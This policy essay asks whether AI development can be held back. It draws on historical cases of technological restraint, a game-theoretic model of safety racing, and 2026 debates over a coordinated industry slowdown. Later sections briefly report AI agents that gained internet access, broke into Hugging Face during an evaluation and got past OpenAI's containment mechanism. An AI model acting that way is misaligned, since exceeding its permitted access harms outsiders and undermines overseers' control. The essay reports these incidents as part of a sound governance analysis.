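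Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI in determinist terms, as an outside force acting on Americans. Yet Sanders also wants a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care that doesn't depend on having a job. These measures would change who gains from AI without changing what a model can do.

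Competition can make a particular use of AI seem as unavoidable as AI itself. A hospital that keeps its night nurses may lose money to one that replaces them with AI. Dafoe described a similar pressure among rival states.

But a government can often relieve the pressure on hospitals without a treaty. If it lets them use unreliable AI, the harm falls mainly on patients in its own country, so it has a reason to tighten the rules whatever other countries do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, because an unsafe reactor mostly harms people who live near it. They exclude military AI because it raises different problems. The comparison is also weaker for companies that sell abroad, because a rule that protects their workers may lose them customers to competitors in countries without one.

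## Whether societies have given up tempting technologies

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that every country capable of building atomic weapons had built them. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. People who reject the claim that AI progress is inevitable often cite this history, though determinists can reply that some countries did build the weapons.

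### Two collections of cases

Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, abandoned it or never built it. He says many need much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it applies to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay are very mixed. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but this is a poor example of restraint, since nobody can decide against an invention they haven't thought of. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Governments cancelled nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network that resembled an early internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on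 Hiroshima.

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, uses a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023):

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
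|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering: spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and campaigners opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | Billions or tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and thousands of lives or more | Costly regulation, referendums and government decisions |
| Human challenge trials: infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more, for COVID-19 | Ethics committees |

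These figures are rough. Heninger assumes that challenge trials would have brought COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier. On that assumption, one of his methods gives about 100,000 fewer American deaths, while another gives 20,000. Kirsten Lyke, an infectious disease specialist quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, pointed out that American researchers were able to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. The virus was common enough that they didn't need to infect anyone.

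A bigger problem is that the people who could have acted would have received little of this value. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year from geoengineering, which is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the gain to the world. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions from an earlier vaccine that saved everyone else trillions. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of reactors or geoengineering systems would.

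Geoengineering also shows how much a norm can depend on a few people. Researchers published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. According to AI Impacts, scientists have since tried twice to test the method outdoors, and opponents helped stop both experiments. But in April 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. A few balloons can't cool the planet, but the company didn't need a research grant or a climate scientist's approval to launch them.

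### Nuclear weapons

The first attempts to hold back the bomb failed. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their results secret, but he had limited success at best. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in this history, and several of them treat that refusal as a warning to any country that proposes AI rules while it leads in AI.

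Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had started one and 10 had acquired usable weapons. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 instead of 17.) Maas, whose count ranges from 31 to 38, says that governments abandoned most of the programmes they undertook or considered. This is true only if we include countries that considered a programme but never started one. About two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got the bomb, but ten of the 17 that started a programme did. Governments found it easier to decide against the bomb early than to give up a programme they were already paying for. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop AI, because companies and governments have already spent heavily on it.

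In Asterisk, Robichaud argues that most countries without the bomb decided it wasn't worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on condition that those allies didn't acquire it. Exporters restricted the sale of nuclear equipment, and countries that cheated risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures.

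The system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began with weak inspections, and several countries with active weapons programmes refused to join. India's nuclear test in 1974 frightened other governments into tightening the rules. The CIA thought that ten more countries might follow India, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs.

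Countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 between them. The world total had fallen to about 12,187 by January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired that February. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* adds that persistent public support in South Korea and Poland for acquiring or sharing nuclear weapons has raised doubts about whether those countries will keep forgoing them.

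### Biological weapons

Bill Joy's favourite precedent was President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks within three years.

Nixon's reasons were probably less noble than Joy's account suggests. A government review had concluded that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* disputes that conclusion, because secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill huge numbers of people. It suggests that officials feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons, and so wanted everyone to think germs were useless. If so, the United States gave up a weapon it did not need, partly to discourage enemies who might have more use for it.

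The Soviet Union, by contrast, expanded its biological weapons programme even as it agreed to ban such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme. It grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

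A laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989 and told officials there about the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it, while Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

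American agencies may have made cheating more tempting. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception didn't affect Soviet leaders' decision. But without inspections, those leaders had no simple way to check which American story was true.

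The biological weapons treaty still seems to have done some good. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the taboo against these weapons is limiting their spread for now, despite the lack of enforcement. But Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports that the US State Department believes North Korea has an offensive programme. In 2022 the treaty's members ended a 21-year deadlock and agreed to discuss verification again. Their working group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). The group was still revising a draft in August 2026.

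### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Most countries condemned or banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since.

Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning succeeded simply because so few people wanted clones. Most people who need help to have a child can use fertility treatment or donors. The long wait for benefits, which Barnett and colleagues emphasise, probably helped too. A dictator who cloned his best general would have to wait about thirty years for the clone to grow into an officer, and the clone might choose another career.

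Scientists were also wary of editing the genes of human embryos that would become babies, but one determined researcher with fairly ordinary equipment was enough to break that norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and he later went to prison. The norm against human cloning may have held mainly because cloning attracted fewer volunteers.

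### Nuclear power

Austria finished building a nuclear power station in the 1970s and never switched it on, because 50.5% of voters rejected it in a referendum. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of their plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. France faced the same fears but still gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

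The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, some while plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. New projects became rare, so engineers had little chance to learn how to build reactors more cheaply.

AI Impacts estimates that with better regulation, nuclear power could save Americans $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year if it replaced coal as the source of a fifth of the country's electricity. But coal supplied only about a fifth in 2022, so reactors would have to replace all of it. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and almost no money.

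Countries could give up nuclear power because they had other fuels, but that doesn't explain why Italy did and France didn't. Voters and governments made that choice, and they can reverse it. In 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025) report that technology companies looking for electricity to run AI have helped revive worldwide interest in reactors.

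### Encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials with a warrant decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving officials that access, and hardly anyone bought phones containing the chip.

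By 2000 the government had abandoned most of the export controls. Sandberg blames their failure on how easily people could copy code and on the growth of trade over the internet. Online shops, for example, needed encryption to take card payments safely.

The export controls on encryption had some effect while they lasted. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted this way in eight days. So the policy mostly harmed ordinary foreign customers, since anyone determined to get strong encryption could download it.

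### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

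In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science of the danger of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. They asked researchers not to create such organisms, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue, because some could make useful drugs. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should be. By the end of that year, nobody had built a mirror bacterium.

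The researchers who called for restraint thought the technology was at least another ten years away, so there has been little temptation yet to ignore their call. But they made it before any company depended on the technology or many scientists had built careers on it. Sandberg notes that people rarely notice a technology while they still have the most power over it, and AI is already past that point.

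### Which conditions seem to matter

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce the rules. The table separates some of these conditions and adds others drawn from the cases. "Yes" means the condition favours restraint.

| Technology | Good substitute | Slow payoff | Builder can't keep the gains | Visible facilities | Few capable builders | Public aversion | Result so far |
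|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | A treaty, with massive cheating |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No known births |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Some countries gave it up |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No | No | The controls failed |
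| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell |
| Advanced AI | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Undecided |

Some of these scores need explaining. Only countries with a suitable ally can rely on its protection instead of having their own nuclear bomb. A bomb takes years to build, but it can deter an enemy as soon as it exists. A country with nuclear weapons hardly needs biological ones, which work slowly and might infect its own people. A human clone would be free to work for someone other than its creator. The owner of a reactor can sell its electricity but can't charge the neighbours for cleaner air. Chemists can make most useful mirror molecules without mirror cells, and few laboratories could attempt to build the cells.

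Anyone who scores past cases already knows how they ended, and six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Still, comparing nuclear and biological weapons is informative. People find both horrifying, but plants that make nuclear fuel are hard to hide, whereas a germ-weapons factory can look like a vaccine factory. Public aversion may persuade governments to ban a weapon, but they also need a way to check who is obeying the ban.

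AI scores badly on the first three conditions. Nothing else can do such a wide range of work, and a company can start selling a new model within weeks of finishing it. The other three conditions are less clear. Frontier developers need enormous data centres, which are easy to see, but Korzekwa points out that a building full of chips might be training an AI or updating a search engine. Only a few companies lead the field, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) counts tens of firms and countries developing AI. Many people fear AI, but many of them also use it every week.

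Maas reaches a similar judgement. Governments found it easier to drop technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. Neither description fits AI well. Hatz lists other differences that critics have found between AI and nuclear weapons, including the large role of private companies and experts' disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

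AI therefore falls somewhere between nuclear weapons and encryption. Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes scarce equipment and a large site. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who gets hold of it can copy it as easily as Zimmermann's program. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that it is harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology. Governments have a much better chance of controlling who trains the most powerful models than who uses them after a leak.

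### Whether any case could prove determinists wrong

Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies with "quick, overwhelming" advantages, so it doesn't cover cloning or nuclear power. This limit is fair. A cloned baby would take a couple of decades to grow up, so anyone could have predicted in 1996 that cloning people would offer no quick advantage.

A critic would need to refute them with a technology that people expected to bring such advantages, that several countries or companies could have built, and that nobody built for a long time. None of the cases here meets all three conditions. The gains from geoengineering would go mostly to people who hadn't paid for it. Nixon's advisers saw little military value in biological weapons, and Soviet leaders, who evidently saw more, broke a treaty to develop them.

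Nuclear weapons are the closest case, and Barnett and colleagues themselves regard them as a true test. They are right that nobody prevented the bomb, but dozens of countries would have it if its advantages had been impossible to refuse. Determinists can answer that Canada and Australia went without it because they had American protection. Sweden belonged to no alliance and still gave up its programme, though it may have expected American help in a war. South Africa destroyed its bombs when it felt less threatened. These explanations are all plausible, but together they reduce the determinist claim to the undisputed one that countries build powerful weapons unless they have a good reason not to.

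Barnett and colleagues' other examples don't test the claim very well. Catholic rulers failed to control printing, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States failed to contain encryption. In each case the technology already existed, and a government was trying to stop it from spreading. Those failures are a good reason to doubt that a government could recall a leaked AI model, but they are much weaker evidence that governments couldn't agree not to train one.

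Determinists also have to show that AI meets their own standard. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations will take decades to benefit fully from AI, its economic advantages may be overwhelming but won't come quickly. Their case is stronger for cyberattacks and weapons, where one side might gain a great deal within months.

### Projects that might never have worked

The surveys may also make restraint look more common than it is. Maas includes electric cars, which were popular in America in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this explanation much too weak and pointed out that batteries had improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Drivers in 1910 had much worse batteries, so they could reasonably have preferred petrol cars for practical reasons.

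Other cases have the same problem. The United States stopped trying to control the weather over Vietnam, and countries banned such attacks in 1977. But Sandberg notes that the method was unreliable and that nobody has made it militarily useful since. Maas also lists a project to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The air force did launch the needles, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

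In reply, Maas makes the good point that hindsight also works in the other direction. When a government drops a project because of its risks, people later assume it would never have worked. Plans that nobody carried out also leave few traces, so historians probably miss many of them. He thinks some governments did hold back because of danger, treaties or public pressure, even if others only wanted to save money.

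Secrecy can make restraint look more successful than it is. In 1988 a researcher might well have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly still developing them. A list of successes also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has listed the cases where people were tempted and went ahead. Maas's 160 cases might be most of the dangerous technologies that people seriously considered, or only a small fraction of them.

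### Delay, limited use and abandonment

Delay is the easiest kind of restraint to find. Ethics committees delayed COVID-19 challenge trials until ordinary trials had made them much less useful. American regulators slowed nuclear power for decades without banning it.

Societies also often limit who may use a technology or what they may use it for. From the seventeenth century, Japan's rulers tightly controlled the making of guns, but they kept some guns for themselves, and many villagers used guns to scare animals off their crops. In 1995 countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no one had yet used in battle. Armies still developed lasers that dazzle.

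It is much harder to show that societies have given up a technology permanently. Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight". Human cloning is perhaps the best candidate, but the ban on it is only about thirty years old.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize worries that a long ban on AI progress would require a global police state, partly because better methods might eventually let someone build advanced AI on a home computer. Heninger replies in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that such fears haven't come true with other technologies. Italy kept out nuclear reactors without a police state. But better methods won't let anyone build a reactor at home. If algorithmic progress continues, a ban on advanced AI would need more intrusive enforcement every year.

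AI may also leave less room for failure. As Korzekwa points out, someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, a rule that nine countries ignored would be useless as a permanent ban, though it could still delay the danger if those nine were several years behind everyone else.

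## Whether competing developers can hold back

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an agreement to slow down would need few signatures. But any one of them could win customers and investors by carrying on while the others waited. A leader can take precautions without much risk of being overtaken if its rivals are far behind or don't much mind losing, and if the precautions take little time.

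### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes these conditions with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

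A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. It has no reason to overtake if

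*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader also wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. Its safety is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the second team's choice looks like this:

| Leader's safety | Value to the second team of losing | Value to the second team of overtaking |
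|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the leader began with every precaution, the second team would cut its own safety to get ahead, and the leader would cut its safety in response. This would continue until the leader's safety level fell to 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.2, the leader could take every precaution and there would be no disaster.

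Safety research can help even if the teams stay just as hostile. Suppose researchers halve the time that precautions take, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. The second team then has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader's safety doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Cutting the time to 40% of what it was originally would eliminate the risk.

But in this model, safety research helps only if one team is ahead. Two evenly matched teams would give up every precaution to gain even a little speed, so safety would fall to zero unless precautions didn't slow them down at all.

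### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
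|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the leader's lead, which averages a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

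Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety, but without any such information it can only guess whether cutting would help. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were this ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about where they stand, since they can test a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale.

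AI companies could still share some kinds of information, because only information about capability increases the risk in the model. Companies that want to agree on precautions have to know how careful the others are being, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder to build. They suggest that teams could reduce the danger by sharing discoveries, merging, or agreeing to take more precautions than competition would otherwise allow.

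### What the model leaves out

The model has one race with one winner, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Real companies release one AI system after another, and a small accident can frighten them into being more careful before a large one happens. They may also disagree about how dangerous a system is. A team that wrongly thinks its AI is safe will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

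In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum thread about the model, readers pointed out that a team may need some safety precautions to make an AI that is effective in the real world. If so, those precautions wouldn't slow a company down. One reader suggested adding a government regulator. If a regulator could reliably make both teams take every precaution, the leader would still win and neither team would have to trust the other.

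The model probably underestimates the precautions that evenly matched companies would take. It implies that they would take none, yet today's leading developers are closely matched and all spend money on safety. Customers, courts and their own employees give them reasons to do so that are unrelated to the race. These reasons are weaker for expensive or hidden precautions, so the model better predicts whether a company will delay its next training run than whether it will train a chatbot to refuse to write malware.

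### From lone pauses to a joint one

A company that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to promise to stop by itself. Anthropic dropped its commitments to stop unilaterally in February 2026, and by June it was asking for a way to stop jointly with other developers. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wanted AI companies and governments to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They feared that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement.

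Anthropic said that all the leading developers would have to join a slowdown and prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company modeled this idea on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to continue at full speed.

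Anthropic hadn't slowed down by then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* gives the company's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when a typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. But this fits a sincere call as well as an insincere one, because a company that wants everyone to stop may still think it pointless to stop alone.

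OpenAI then paused alone twice, both times briefly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

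These pauses are good evidence that a company can interrupt its most valuable work without an agreement. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, since its agents had already broken into another company and it needed to prevent that from happening again. It used the second pause to deal with a fault in its containment and then resumed. A pause to let safety research catch up would have to last much longer and would benefit the company less obviously.

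### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September Amodei set out three steps by which companies might slow down together. First, each frontier developer would admit a team of outside evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

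Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI did the same, and that the evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops. The first step wouldn't slow anybody down by itself, but Amodei values it because companies can't rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

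Altman supported pacing and said it would be well worth it, adding that AI progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could have been. Musk replied, "Dario is right." That summer, Musk had proposed that competitors test each other's models for a week or two and point out problems. Rivals would search hard for faults, though they might also exaggerate what they found or learn things that helped them catch up. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models.

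Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He thinks each company already has enough reason to be careful, because customers don't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse, its AI agent, for several months to make it safe, without first asking other companies to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed that companies should fix unsafe products themselves, but said they should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

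The delay to Muse supports Zuckerberg's point. Meta had good reason to wait, because it would lose customers if its shopping agent bought the wrong things. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't their customer, during an evaluation of models that OpenAI hadn't sold to anyone. Customers had no chance to reject those models. Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but it deters a company much less if the harm could exceed the company's assets.

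Zuckerberg also said that Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing to build systems that improve themselves. If every company did this, progress might slow without an agreement. But outsiders can't tell from this statement how Meta divides its computing power, or whether it will change its plans if a rival pulls ahead.

China's government was less welcoming than Altman. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It had some grounds for this, because Amodei's essay asked for China's cooperation but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack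 down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while limiting China's access to the best chips. Amodei's answer is that an American lead gives developers time to be careful. The race model partly supports him, since safety in the model rises with the lead, but it also falls as hostility grows. Doubling both the lead and China's hostility would leave safety unchanged, so chip controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the hostility.

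Trump seemed to want no slowdown. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Whom a slowdown would help

Critics of the plan often say it would benefit the companies already ahead. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed deliberate pacing but said it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead longer, and rules it helped write may suit the way it already works.

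The first example of the race partly supports this charge. If the two teams race, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both agree to take every precaution, these rise to 1 and 0.5. The leader gains twice as much, so the critics are right about who benefits most. But the second team also does better than it would by racing, so the leader's self-interest is a poor reason for the second team to refuse.

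A better reason to worry is that the second team could do even better by cheating. If the leader kept its promise, the second team could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get an expected payoff of almost 0.8. An agreement would therefore need inspectors. The leader could also offer the second team a share of the gains, such as access to its models. If that reduced enmity to 0.2, the second team would gain nothing by cheating. Amodei's plan includes inspectors, but its offer to China is mainly protection from a danger that China may think is smaller than he does.

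The people who oppose a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if companies race, and a company that is behind may hope to catch up. Everyone in this argument stands to gain or lose billions of dollars, so their motives can't settle it. It is more useful to ask what each of them is willing to give up. Amodei gave up something by admitting evaluators before anyone else had to, though a company with nothing to hide loses little by being inspected.

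### Customers sue

The agreement in the race example benefits both teams, and there are no customers it could hurt. But if companies agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers may wait longer for better models and pay more for the old ones. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to make such agreements, even with good intentions.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the executives' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. The case looks difficult to win, because several people can endorse an essay without agreeing to do anything, and courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar statements or behaviour. The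 companies hadn't behaved similarly either, since they kept releasing models at their own pace.

Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage executives from meeting to discuss how fast to develop AI. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different activities. Companies can publish a method for containing agents without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay their next models by six months would look a lot like a cartel.

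In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but probably not for the limits on progress in Amodei's second step, which would be legally safer if Congress imposed them.

### The White House accord

The White House invited the companies to agree on something milder. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence, with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. People who had disagreed in public two weeks earlier could sign because the text begins from Zuckerberg's position that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

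The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". First, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

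None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

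The accord probably required the companies to change little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of its practices, which don't always work. For example, the model behind the attack on Hugging Face got past OpenAI's internal mechanism for keeping its models off the internet. The outside auditors could be the most valuable part of the accord if they are free to publish their findings, but each company is to choose its own auditors.

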